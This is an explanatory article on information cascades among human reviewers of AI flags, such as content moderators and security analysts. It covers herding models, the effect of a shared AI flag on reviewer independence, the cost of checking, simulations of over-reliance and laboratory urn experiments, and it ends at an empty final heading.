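# Information cascades among human reviewers of AI output

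## What reviewers of AI output are shown about their colleagues' decisions

An information cascade occurs when people make decisions one after another and each follows the earlier choices they can see, regardless of their own judgment. The later decisions then add no evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s. It is relevant to AI because companies, hospitals and security teams employ people to check AI output, and their tools often show them what colleagues have already decided.

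Suppose a content moderator opens a post that a classifier has marked "violates policy". A note beside the post shows that colleagues upheld the last nine flags like this one. She suspects the post is satire, but she has little time to decide. Moderators in India interviewed by the researcher Tania Chatterjee had to get through around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

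Suppose a reviewer doubts an AI flag on a post, and a note on her screen says that nine colleagues upheld the flag on similar posts. How much weight the note deserves depends on how those colleagues decided, which the note doesn't show. If all nine read their posts and made up their own minds, the flag has a good track record on posts of this type, though hers may be an exception. If two did that and seven went along with them, the note reflects only two independent judgments. If all nine mostly trusted the flag, the note adds little to the flag itself, which she has already seen.

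A reviewer is a person who decides whether an AI output or flag is right, before or after it takes effect. An AI flag is a system's verdict on a case, such as "malicious" or "suspicious". The reviewer's private judgment is what she would conclude from the case without seeing the flag or her colleagues' decisions. The peer record is whatever she can see of earlier reviewers' decisions on the same case or similar ones. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. A peer record can lead to either error. For example, seeing nine overrides in a row could make the tenth reviewer too ready to reject a correct flag.

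### The forms a peer record takes

The most direct information a reviewer can be shown is a colleague's decision on the same case. Ozone, the moderation tool of the social network Bluesky, has a new beta workflow that gives every user report a timeline of its history. According to AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026), each entry shows the moderator's name and picture, the time, and any notes on the action. A senior moderator who picks up an escalated report can therefore see a colleague's opinion and the reasons for it before forming her own. By contrast, the console Coop never gives two moderators the same job, according to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*. Moderators therefore have no earlier verdict to copy, but a job normally gets only one verdict. They can still read their teammates' internal comments.

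Other tools show decisions on similar cases. Security teams record a disposition for each alert, such as true positive, false positive or benign. *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) presents a Microsoft feature that lets analysts look up how teammates classified similar alerts so they can "triage with more confidence". ServiceNow's *Find similar alerts* gives the purpose as resolving similar alerts in the same way. Consistency is a reasonable goal, but a team that aims for it will produce matching dispositions whether or not they are correct, so its agreement isn't evidence that they are.

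A tally reduces the record of past decisions to a number. Ozone's queue view shows counts of strikes, suspensions and takedowns next to each report, along with the last action note. Reviewers can read the counts quickly, which matters at 15 seconds an item, but the counts don't show how each decision was reached. A count of nine could mean nine independent judgments or one judgment that was copied eight times. Ozone's counts also cover the account's past, and a user with four strikes can still write a harmless post.

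Colleagues' past decisions are harder to recognise once a system has turned them into a recommendation. Microsoft's *Triage and investigate incidents with guided responses* describes an assistant that learns from previous investigations and suggests whether an incident is a true positive, a false positive or informational. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports millions of these recommendations across thousands of customers. Elastic's *Alert analysis workflow* describes a comparable system that collects context on a new alert, including how analysts closed similar alerts, passes it all to a language model, and writes the model's verdict back onto the alert with a confidence score and a rationale.

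An analyst who reads that verdict and then looks up how colleagues closed similar alerts will probably feel that she has consulted two sources, though they are largely the same source. By default, the workflow also closes an alert automatically when the model is at least 85% confident that it is a false positive. If those closures later count among the "similar alerts", the system will be learning partly from its own output.

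The form in which a colleague's decision is shown may affect how strongly it influences a reviewer. In a laboratory experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, subjects were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy the predecessor's action, even though the two were equally informative by design. The subjects weren't security analysts, and the advice came from a person, so the result is only weak evidence of how reviewers would behave.

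Software can also apply a past decision to new copies without another review. VMware lets an analyst who closes an alert also close all future alerts with the same threat ID. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that automatic image matching can amplify one wrong decision. No reviewer is following another in these cases, but the effect on the record is much the same as in a cascade, because many outcomes come from one judgment.

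### Why reviewers agree

Reviewers often agree because the answer is obvious, and this kind of agreement is no cause for concern. For example, ten analysts who have never met will reach the same verdict on an email that links to a fake bank login page.

Reviewers also all see the AI flag, a shared signal that should count as one piece of evidence however many of them rely on it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, for social media users who judge news stories with an AI credibility label attached. They point out that agreement among these users may reflect accumulated human evidence or repeated reliance on the same prediction. An observer who treats ten such verdicts as ten independent opinions commits correlation neglect. Professional reviewers presumably have more knowledge of their own than casual readers do, but anyone who counts their verdicts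 faces the same problem.

Reviewers also learn from one another, often sensibly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) starts from the premise that it is rational to look at earlier decisions, because the people who made them may know something important. An analyst who sees that a colleague closed the same alert last week may rightly infer that the colleague traced it to a scheduled backup. But if she closes the alert on that basis, her own doubts stay out of the record, and the next person sees two closures even though only one analyst investigated. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a grimmer example, in which patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

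Anchoring is the influence of a value or verdict seen first on a later judgment. It differs from learning because it can occur even if the reviewer doesn't consider the earlier verdict informative. A moderator who has just read "violates policy, upheld" looks for the violation, and an ambiguous joke starts to look like one. This is an error because the verdict carries more weight than it would have if she had read the post first. Blind review addresses this directly by hiding earlier decisions until the reviewer has recorded her own.

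Reviewers may also follow their colleagues for fear of standing out. Bikhchandani and colleagues list concern for reputation and a taste for conformity among the reasons behaviour converges even when nobody learns anything. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, offers some experimental support. Participants' responses to other people's contrary choices fit social pressure better than a real change of mind, and the same answers had less influence when they came from an "AI model". Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the result may not carry over to judgements about malware.

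However, moderators have a practical reason to worry about dissenting. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, guidance from a professional association for trust and safety staff, describes a common way to measure quality, in which peers or a quality team review a sample of decisions again. If a moderator's score depends on whether a second person agrees with her, the safe verdict is the one she expects that person to give. Choosing it can be rational, but her decision then no longer reflects what she thinks.

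Norms can also determine whether a team trusts the tool at all. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites earlier research in which watching others use AI raised adoption more than learning how accurate the AI was. That finding is about whether people use a system, which is only indirectly related to whether they accept its output on a given case.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad outputs, and a bad output gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches four fifths of the bad outputs that the first one misses, so 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get through.

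Now let the second reviewer copy the first half the time, without regard to the case, and judge independently the other half. When she copies, the pair misses whatever the first reviewer missed, 20%. When she doesn't, the pair misses 4%. The average is 12%, three times the independent rate. In general, for a miss rate *m* and a copying share *c*, the joint miss rate is

*m*² + *c* × *m*(1 − *m*)

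When *m* is 20%, each additional ten percentage points of copying lets through another 1.6% of all bad outputs. At full copying, the pair misses 20% of bad outputs, so the second reviewer catches none that the first missed.

A third reviewer helps less when reviewers copy each other. Three independent reviewers would jointly miss 0.8%. If the second and third each copy the first reviewer half the time, the three jointly miss 7.2%, which is worse than two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions.

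The second reviewer misses 20% whether she copies her colleague or judges for herself, so a quality programme that samples her decisions one at a time will measure the same accuracy either way. But copying creates a harmful overlap between her mistakes and her colleague's, which a manager can detect only by comparing their decisions on the same items.

### Telling a cascade from mere influence

Looking at pairs is still not enough to show that reviewers influence each other, because a team can also let through 12% of bad outputs when nobody sees a colleague's decision. Suppose 100 of 900 bad outputs are so well disguised that every reviewer misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of the other 800. One reviewer alone then misses 180 of the 900, or 20%. Two reviewers both miss the 100 disguised outputs and 8 others, or 12% of the total.

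For bad outputs, an ordinary audit would produce the same figures for the half-copying pair and the pair that struggles with hard cases: each reviewer misses 20%, both miss the same 12%, and they give the same verdict 84% of the time. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer would cut the copying pair's joint misses from 12% to 4%. It would not help the other pair, which needs better training or better tools.

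The formal literature makes a similar distinction between herding and cascades. People herd when they converge on the same decision because of others' decisions, which can happen without a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues define a person as being in a cascade when her best choice is the same whatever her private information. They stress that a long run of identical choices is not part of the definition, since such runs can occur without a cascade. In the model in *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010), a cascade entails that everyone acts alike, but people can all act alike while the evidence in the public record is still growing.

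Evidence of a cascade has to include information about reviewers' private judgments. The two main ways to get it are to record a reviewer's judgment before she sees her colleagues' decisions and to compare reviewers who see those decisions with similar reviewers who are not shown them.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance on AI in two ways, both of which transfer easily to colleagues' decisions. Where participants gave an initial answer, it takes the cases in which that answer differed from the AI's and counts how often people switched, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Where they gave no initial answer, it compares them with a control group that received no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with a verdict but only 10% of the people who saw it do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%.

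Either method can establish influence, but a cascade also requires that the final decision no longer depend on the private judgment. Suppose 100 moderators are in the same position as the moderator with the nine upheld flags, and each writes down a view before seeing the note. At that point, 60 would uphold the flag and 40 would override it. If 57 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 uphold it after reading the note, the influence is strong, but the next reviewer can still learn something from an override, since it comes far more often from people who doubted the flag. If all 100 uphold it, their decisions no longer reflect their private views, and the tenth, eleventh and twelfth entries in the record add no evidence about the post.

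Recording reviewers' private judgments can reduce the influence being measured, because people who have committed to an answer in writing may defend it. A hidden-record comparison avoids this problem but yields only group averages, so it can't identify which reviewers deferred to their colleagues. If reviewers record their judgments after seeing the AI flag, the flag has already had its effect, and the comparison isolates only the added effect of colleagues' decisions.

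Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, were able to separate the two phenomena because they asked subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices. Workplace records rarely make this possible. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, describes the difficulty for financial markets, where researchers have data on trades but not on what traders privately believed, and so struggle to tell one cause of herding from another. Similarly, an alert queue records the disposition, the analyst's name and the time of closing, but not what the analyst would have decided before she opened the list of similar alerts.

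## The theory of cascades when every reviewer sees the same AI flag

A mathematical model can specify the private judgments that workplace records leave out, and trace which of them ever reach the record.

### The classical model

Banerjee published one of the two founding models of cascades in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published the other the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, and used it to explain why people in a group often behave alike and why their behaviour can change abruptly. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues sets out a simple version that fits a review team with little change.

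Before anyone reviews it, a post is equally likely to break the rules or comply with them. Reviewers decide one at a time whether to remove it. Each forms a private judgment, which is right with probability *q* and independent of her colleagues' judgments. She sees every earlier decision but not the judgment behind it, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. If a judgment is right 70% of the time, the odds that it is right are 7 to 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

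*L*(*q*) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so on this scale the values add. A judgment of "violation" adds 0.85 to a reviewer's total, and a judgment of "no violation" subtracts 0.85. The reviewer removes the post if her total is above zero.

The first reviewer has only her own judgment, so her decision reveals it. Suppose she removes the post. The second reviewer then starts from +0.85. If he also sees a violation, his total is 1.69 and he removes the post. If he sees none, his total is zero and he keeps the post, because the survey assumes that an undecided person follows his own judgment. Either way, his decision reveals what he thought.

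If the first two reviewers both remove the post, the third starts from 1.69. If she sees no violation, her total is still 0.85, so she removes the post either way. Her decision therefore adds no information to the record. The fourth reviewer can work this out, so he also starts from 1.69 and removes the post, as does everyone after him.

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, an average of three or four act on their own judgment before the cascade begins, and the cascade reaches the right answer 84.5% of the time. A majority vote of 11 reviewers who can't see each other's decisions is right about 92% of the time. The order of the judgments also matters. If the first two reviewers see a violation and the next nine don't, all 11 remove the post.

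A cascade is fragile because it rests on little evidence. If someone publishes one more independent judgment that the post is harmless, the total drops from 1.69 to 0.85, and the next reviewer's own view matters again.

### Adding one AI flag

Lu and colleagues add a single AI prediction, which is right with probability α and which every reviewer in the sequence sees. On the same scale, this prediction is worth ln(α / (1 − α)). Because the reviewers share it, it is added to the total once, before the first reviewer decides.

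A reviewer's decision can reveal her private judgment only if a different judgment would have changed it. This requires the total before she decides to lie between −*L*(*q*) and +*L*(*q*). If the flag is at least as accurate as one reviewer, the flag alone puts the total at or beyond one of these limits. (Lu and colleagues assume that a person whose evidence is exactly balanced goes with the public evidence.) The first reviewer therefore upholds the flag whether or not she agrees with it. Because her decision carries no information about the post, every later reviewer is in the same position, and no private judgment enters the record.

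Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a forerunner of this result. If a public announcement is slightly more accurate than one person's judgment and comes out before anyone decides, everyone follows it, and people do worse on average than they would have without it. A slightly better-informed person who decides first has a similar effect. They note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most influential opinions until last. A review tool that shows the AI flag as soon as a case opens instead puts an influential opinion first.

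### A weak flag, step by step

Suppose the reviewers are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time. When the AI flags a post as a violation, the flag raises the log-odds of a violation by 0.41. A reviewer's own judgment shifts them by 0.85, so the first reviewer follows her own judgment even when it disagrees with the flag.

If the first reviewer sees a violation, the total rises to 1.25 and she upholds the flag. The second reviewer starts from 1.25, and if he sees no violation, his total falls only to 0.41. So once the first reviewer has upheld the flag, the second reviewer and everyone after him uphold it whatever they see.

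If the first reviewer sees no violation, the total falls to −0.44 and she overrides the flag. The second reviewer's decision still depends on his own judgment. If he also sees no violation, the total falls to −1.29, and everyone after him overrides the flag. If he does see one, the total returns to 0.41, and the third reviewer starts from the same total as the first.

Now suppose the flag is wrong. Each reviewer then sees no violation with probability 0.7. The first two both do so with probability 0.49, and the team overturns the flag. With probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the first reviewer overrides, the second upholds, and the process starts again. The chance *P* that the team overturns a wrong flag is therefore

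*P* = 0.49 + 0.21 × *P*, which gives *P* = 0.49 / 0.79 ≈ 0.62

If the flag is right, the first reviewer agrees with it with probability 0.7, and the process starts again with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. So the team keeps a right flag with probability 0.7 / 0.79, or about 89%. Overall, the team gives the right answer 78% of the time. On average, only 1.6 reviewers act on their own judgment when the flag is right and 2.2 when it is wrong, even if the team has hundreds of members.

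In the survey's version of the model, the same team would be right 84.5% of the time without a flag. An informative flag can therefore do harm, because one reviewer who agrees with it can settle a question that would otherwise take two. But the weak flag helps if undecided reviewers follow the record instead of their own judgment, because a team without a flag then copies its first member and is right 70% of the time.

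### Why a better flag can make the team worse

The 62% and 89% don't depend on the accuracy of the flag, as long as the flag is less accurate than a reviewer. A better AI raises the share of flags that are right but doesn't help the team correct the rest. Once the AI is as accurate as a reviewer, the team stops correcting it altogether. Lu and colleagues' formulas give these figures for reviewers who are right 70% of the time:

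| AI accuracy | Right flags the team keeps | Wrong flags the team overturns | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 62% | 78% |
| 69% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| 71% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 69% to 71% lowers the team's accuracy by nine percentage points. The AI then has to reach about 80% before the team is as accurate as it was before.

With a 90% flag, the total starts at 2.20. A reviewer who sees no violation lowers it to 1.35, which still gives the flag a 79% chance of being right, so she should uphold it. Three such doubts together would outweigh the flag, since 3 × 0.85 is more than 2.20, but the team never learns of them because each doubter upholds the flag. If 11 reviewers instead recorded their judgments without seeing each other's, and someone combined these correctly with the flag, the team would overturn 79% of wrong flags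 and be right 96% of the time.

When reviewers work in sequence, always following the flag can still be better than treating it as weak evidence. Lu and colleagues compare these two policies. If reviewers are right 70% of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, always following is better when the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. If leaving a wrong flag in place is twice as bad as overturning a right one, the threshold rises to about 92%, and the team shouldn't always follow a flag that is right 90% of the time.

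The model assumes that reviewers know how accurate the AI is, but real reviewers have to guess, and their behaviour depends on the guess. Lu and colleagues simulated a flag that is right only 55% of the time. When people gave it roughly the right weight, the group was right about 77% of the time. When they believed the flag was more accurate than they were themselves, this fell to 55%, which is worse than having no AI. Trusting a good flag too little does less harm, because the group loses only the flag's information. In the human data Lu and colleagues used to calibrate the model, the average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression, so instant cascades are not inevitable.

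Many tools show a confidence score instead of a bare verdict. A cascade then starts immediately only if the score is more informative than one reviewer's judgment. Every reviewer would follow a flag with 95% confidence, for example, but some might disagree with a flag at 60%. The errors that go uncorrected are therefore the ones the AI makes with high confidence.

The base rate also affects how accurate a flag must be to start an instant cascade. If 62% of the posts in a queue are violations and reviewers are right 70% of the time, a "violation" flag needs to be only 59% accurate, whereas a "no violation" flag needs to be 79% accurate. In a security queue where 90% of alerts are harmless, an analyst who is right 70% of the time would close every alert even without a flag. But the model assumes that a missed attack is as bad as a wasted investigation, which few security teams would accept.

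### What eleven matching verdicts are worth

Suppose a manager learns that 11 reviewers upheld a flag. If she treats their decisions as independent judgments, each right 70% of the time, she will calculate odds of about 11,000 to 1 that the flag is right. If the flag came from a 90% accurate AI and the reviewers all deferred to it, the correct odds are 9 to 1, the same as for the flag alone.

With the 60% flag, the correct odds are 3.5 to 1 once the first reviewer upholds it. These odds reflect one flag and one judgment, however many verdicts the record contains. Lu and colleagues show that a naive observer's excess confidence grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, by about 0.85 on the log-odds scale for each one, so the error is worse with a larger team.

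Reviewers can make the same mistake about each other. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people underestimate how much their predecessors copied, so a growing majority makes everyone more confident even when the majority is wrong. This correlation neglect removes the fragility of the classical cascade. A contrary audit result that would persuade a rational team may have no effect on a reviewer who thinks dozens of colleagues independently reached the opposite conclusion.

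Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, models observers who don't make this mistake. Some people act on a common AI signal and the rest on their own independent judgments. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not which kind of person made them. Shared AI use makes long runs of agreement more common, which Wang calls "echo-herding". But it also gives rational observers a reason to trust those runs less, since many of the decisions in a run may reflect the same signal. Wang calls this the "echo-discount". People who apply the discount keep using their own judgment for longer, which adds evidence to the record.

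If the AI is less accurate than an independent person, the discount makes wrong cascades less likely than in the classical model only when few people use the AI and undecided people choose at random. If undecided people follow their own judgment instead, any amount of AI use makes wrong cascades more likely. If more than half of the group uses the AI, wrong cascades become more likely under either rule.

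With a very accurate AI, the discount makes no difference to the outcome. An AI user whose signal contradicts a long run of decisions will break the run, and the others then infer what the AI predicted and follow it. If independent people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time, the group is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, improving it can make wrong cascades more common. In Wang's example, each increase is three to four percentage points, and the AI has to become another four to five points more accurate to offset it.

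The discount therefore keeps observers from becoming overconfident, but it can't recover judgments that people never expressed. Wang's model fits a team in which some analysts privately consult a chatbot. Lu and colleagues' model is closer to a team whose software shows everyone the same flag, because each reviewer knows that all her colleagues saw it.

Imitation can even make a run of agreement more informative. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies people who see only the last few decisions, like a moderator who reads that colleagues upheld the last nine flags. In its model, some people know the right answer for certain and never copy. Others have no information and imitate only when they see an unbroken run. Their imitation makes runs longer, so the nine visible decisions are more likely to belong to a run of 30 or 40. Informed people have had many chances to break a run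 that long, and the fact that none did is good evidence that the decisions are right.

The effect can be large. Suppose one person in five knows the answer and half of all people would uphold a flag regardless. By Antić and Pei's formula, nine upheld flags in a row multiply the odds that upholding is right by about 5 if uninformed people never imitate, and by about 100 if they always join an unbroken run. This result depends on some people knowing the truth and acting on it. If nobody on the team has better evidence than the flag, a longer run adds no evidence that upholding is right.

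### Two remedies in simulation

Lu and colleagues simulated two ways to keep independent evidence in the record. One gives each person a separate AI prediction instead of a shared one. The other calls in an expert when a group is slow to settle, because groups take longer on average to settle when the AI is wrong.

Separate predictions worked better. In a group that trusted an 85% accurate AI too much, they raised the share of wrong predictions that the group corrected from zero to about 97%, without making it reject correct ones. In a mixed group, where 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% too much, they raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%, and from 77% to 88% when the AI was only 60% accurate.

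These gains come from simulations in which each new prediction is independent of the others. A company that buys three classifiers won't get three independent predictions if their developers trained them on similar data, because the classifiers will tend to fail on the same posts. The simulated groups also had 60 members, each with her own prediction, and few companies would pay for that many reviews of a single post.

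When people gave the AI limited weight, expert review preserved all right predictions and corrected about 70% of wrong ones. The worked example with the 60% flag shows how such figures can arise. If the team calls an expert at the first override, the expert reviews 30% of right flags and keeps them, and reviews 70% of wrong flags and corrects them. The remaining 30% of wrong flags lock in before anyone objects. This policy sends 46% of all flagged posts to an expert. The simulated expert never makes a mistake.

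The same remedy fails when people trust the AI too much, because everyone agrees at once and nothing triggers the review. In the mixed group with the 85% accurate AI, the expert saw only 13% of cases, and the group corrected just 31% of wrong predictions. Expert review is weakest in the groups that most need it. A team that escalates cases when reviewers disagree has the same problem.

Lu and colleagues also simulated a delay in showing the AI's prediction. If the prediction is strong, everyone who sees it follows it, however late it appears. But if more than half of the group has already decided, the recorded majority still reflects the earlier herd. A manager who reads only the tally would then misjudge what the team currently believes.

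### When checking takes effort

So far, reviewers have formed a private judgment at no cost. In practice, a proper check takes time, and the peer record affects whether a reviewer bothers. She should check a flag only if

(chance the flag is wrong) × (chance of catching the error) × (loss from a missed error) > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a check catches 70% of errors, a missed error does 100 units of harm, and the effort of a check is equivalent to 3 units of harm. A reviewer working alone expects a check to prevent 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7 units of harm, more than the 3 units of effort, so she checks.

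Suppose one colleague has already checked the flag and upheld it. If colleagues reach the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the flag is right or wrong, the chance that the flag is wrong falls from 10% to about 4.5%. The gain from another check is then 3.2, which barely covers the cost. After two colleagues have checked and upheld the flag, the chance is 2% and the gain is 1.4, so the third reviewer and everyone after her skip the check.

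Those figures depend on how often checks raise false alarms. If a check never leads a reviewer to reject a correct flag, a colleague's agreement is stronger evidence, and the gains are 7, 2.3 and 0.7, so the second reviewer would already skip the check. The formula also leaves out the harm of overriding a correct flag, so checking a flag that is 90% likely to be correct can be worthwhile here even for a reviewer who is right only 70% of the time. In Lu and colleagues' model, which treats all errors as equally bad, her judgment would never change the decision.

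The third reviewer's reasoning is sound only if her colleagues actually checked. If they also skipped the check, the chance of an error is still 10%, and a check is still worth 7. Two real checks would leave only nine of every 100 wrong flags in place, but the record doesn't show whether her colleagues made them. If she thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that both skipped the check, she should check the flag herself.

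Theoretical papers reach similar conclusions under more general assumptions. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people in the simple model must pay for their private information, only the first person does, however small the price. If an AI flag is more accurate than any reviewer, even the first reviewer wouldn't pay, because her own judgment couldn't change her decision. Reviewers would then stop forming private judgments, so a manager who later asked for their honest views would learn little.

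Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades*, model people who can pay for a public check before they decide. A successful check proves the answer, and a failed one is usually inconclusive. People check to improve their own decision and to earn a reward for the discovery. The first motive is strongest when they are close to undecided and disappears when even a failed check wouldn't change what they do. As long as checks cost something, people make only finitely many, and the group can remain stuck on a wrong answer forever.

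After someone looks for an error and fails to find it, later observers may believe in the error more strongly than they did before. This can happen if her decision to look reveals that she had a private reason to suspect one.

A bonus for finding errors would keep reviewers checking for longer, but not indefinitely. In the numerical example, the third reviewer would check only if the bonus were worth more than 114 to her, on top of the loss of 100 that she prevents. If she checked and upheld the flag, the fourth reviewer would need a bonus of almost 400. The bonus has to grow because each real check makes the next error harder to find.

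### When colleagues' unchecked use is visible

The reviewers in these models learn from colleagues but feel no pressure to conform. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates learning and pressure to conform separately. In it, 400 simulated people repeatedly choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or check it, and they update their trust in the AI as they see results. The main runs use a poor AI and hard tasks, the conditions in which over-reliance is worst.

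Biswas measures over-reliance by the harm from unchecked answers. Accepting a wrong answer counts as 1, accepting a partly correct answer as 0.5, and everything else as 0. When people shared only their experience of the AI, the average harm was between 0.30 and 0.31. It barely changed with the shape of the network or with whether people avoided counting the same source twice. Sharing brought people's levels of trust closer together but did not change the average, because colleagues faced the same mix of tasks and so had similar experiences of the AI.

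In other runs, people could see how many of their neighbours had accepted AI answers without checking, and the model made unchecked use more attractive when it was common. Over-reliance rose to about 0.51, and the share of tasks on which people checked the AI fell from 29% to less than 1%, even though the AI was no worse and the people were no less able. The change was gradual, which Biswas points out would make it harder to notice in a workplace.

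Biswas then tested three remedies at a moderate level of social pressure, where over-reliance was 0.49 and people checked 4% of answers. Making checks visible, so that people checked more when they saw colleagues checking, cut over-reliance to 0.00 and raised checking to 100%. Weakening the influence of unchecked use by 40% reduced over-reliance to 0.39. Making checks easier had the least effect and raised checking only to 12%.

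The complete success of visible checks partly reflects the numbers chosen for the simulation. The pull of visible checking was set more than three times as strong as that of visible unchecked use, and Biswas reports only partial recovery at weaker settings. The simulation also assumes that people find a behaviour more attractive when others do it, and experiments are needed to test whether reviewers behave that way.

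The costly-checking formula and Biswas's model make opposite predictions about visible checks. Under the formula, a reviewer who knows that two colleagues actually checked a flag has a good reason to skip her own check. In Biswas's model, the same information makes her more likely to check, because checking looks normal. The two predictions may apply to different kinds of information. A note that colleagues checked *this* alert makes another check less valuable, whereas a statistic showing that the team checks most alerts could set a norm without giving any evidence that this one is safe.

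### From the models to a review queue

Most of these models assume a question with two possible answers and reviewers whose private mistakes are independent. Reviewers with the same training and guidelines will make some of the same mistakes, so a majority of 11 would be right less than 92% of the time even if nobody saw anyone else's decision.

According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, cascades need not form if people's answers can express fine differences in belief. A reviewer who moves from "90% sure" to "75% sure" after reading a post reveals her doubt, even though she still upholds the flag. But a wider range of answers isn't always enough. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line but gain only if they choose exactly the right one, and they still copy each other's wrong choices. Adding a single middle option, such as "probably benign", can even speed up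 a cascade if people settle on it too early.

Occasional decisive evidence also helps correct wrong cascades. If a few reviewers sometimes find proof, such as a log entry showing that a scheduled backup triggered the alert, one of them will eventually break the cascade. But this may take many reviews if such evidence is rare, and most workplace cases get only one or two.

Reviewers can often write down their reasons, which the basic models don't allow. If every reviewer passed on all her evidence, later reviewers could combine it and would eventually reach the right answer. With the 90% flag, three notes from colleagues who each independently saw no violation would be enough to justify an override, though a moderator with 15 seconds per post will rarely read three notes. Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that wrong cascades remain possible when people share only some of their reasons.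 The same is true when asking a colleague for her reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying her decision becomes the better choice.

The models also assume that everyone reviews the same case, but many peer records describe cases that are only similar. This should weaken a cascade, because the record tells a reviewer less about a new case. Suppose a team is 90% sure that an earlier post broke the rules, and that a new post of the same type has the same answer 70% of the time. Based on the record, the new post is only 66% likely to break the rules (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A reviewer who is right 70% of the time should follow her own judgment if it differs from the record.

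She may not make that adjustment, since a note that colleagues upheld the last nine flags doesn't show how similar the nine posts were. The new post usually also has an AI flag from the same classifier. If that classifier regularly mistakes satire for abuse, all ten flags may contain the same error.

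## Laboratory experiments on people who decide in sequence

The models above assume that reviewers weigh their own judgment and their colleagues' decisions correctly. Experimenters can test this in the laboratory because they give each participant private evidence and know how reliable it is. They can therefore tell when someone went against that evidence and whether doing so was a mistake.

### Guessing the urn

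Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the experiment that most later ones adapt. A die roll determines which of two urns the experimenter uses, and six people try to guess which it is. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark one, and urn B holds two dark balls and one light one. Each participant in turn privately draws one ball, puts it back and announces her guess. She has heard every earlier guess but hasn't seen the balls the others drew. She earns $2 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

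If the first two people guess A based on their own draws and the third draws a dark ball, the odds still favour A by two to one. She should therefore guess A despite her own draw, like the third reviewer in the classical model. Participants usually did this, and cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which the early guesses made one possible.

### Do people follow others often enough?

One experiment of this size can't settle how well people choose between their own evidence and other people's, because each situation comes up only a few times. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, therefore pooled 13 experiments. The combined data cover 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, according to a passage quoted by Hanson in *The Wisdom Of Others*. Weizsäcker used the data to estimate, for each situation, whether going against one's own draw would have been the better choice.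 This method accounts for earlier participants sometimes guessing badly, which makes them less worth following than they are in theory.

When participants would have done better to follow others against their own draw, they did so only 44% of the time. On average, they switched only when the odds that their own draw was misleading were better than two to one, whereas someone who wants to be right should switch at anything better than even odds. The third participant in the example above, who faces odds of exactly two to one, would be about as likely to guess B as A.

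Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a problem with Weizsäcker's estimate. Participants know how reliable a draw is because the experimenter tells them, but Weizsäcker's method inferred the reliability from the draws that happened to occur in each situation. In a small sample, chance can make an informative draw look worthless. In four of the treatments, the method implied that the first person, who has nobody to follow, should guess against her own draw.

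Using the true reliabilities and nearly the same data, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants followed others 60% of the time when that was the more profitable choice, and kept to their own draw 92% of the time when that was more profitable. People therefore give their own evidence too much weight, but less so than the 44% figure suggests. The odds at which the average participant switched also fall, from about two to one to about 1.6 to one.

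The mistake cost participants fairly little. They earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted themselves. *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (2012), by the same three researchers, reports an experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in which participants showed almost no tendency to favour their own draw. The bias may therefore depend on how much practice people get, or on details of the set-up.

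A participant who guesses based on the ball she drew when she should follow the others loses money, but her guess adds evidence to the record. A company that pays for a second reviewer wants that evidence, so this stubbornness is less of a problem for the company than for the participant.

### What happens in longer sequences

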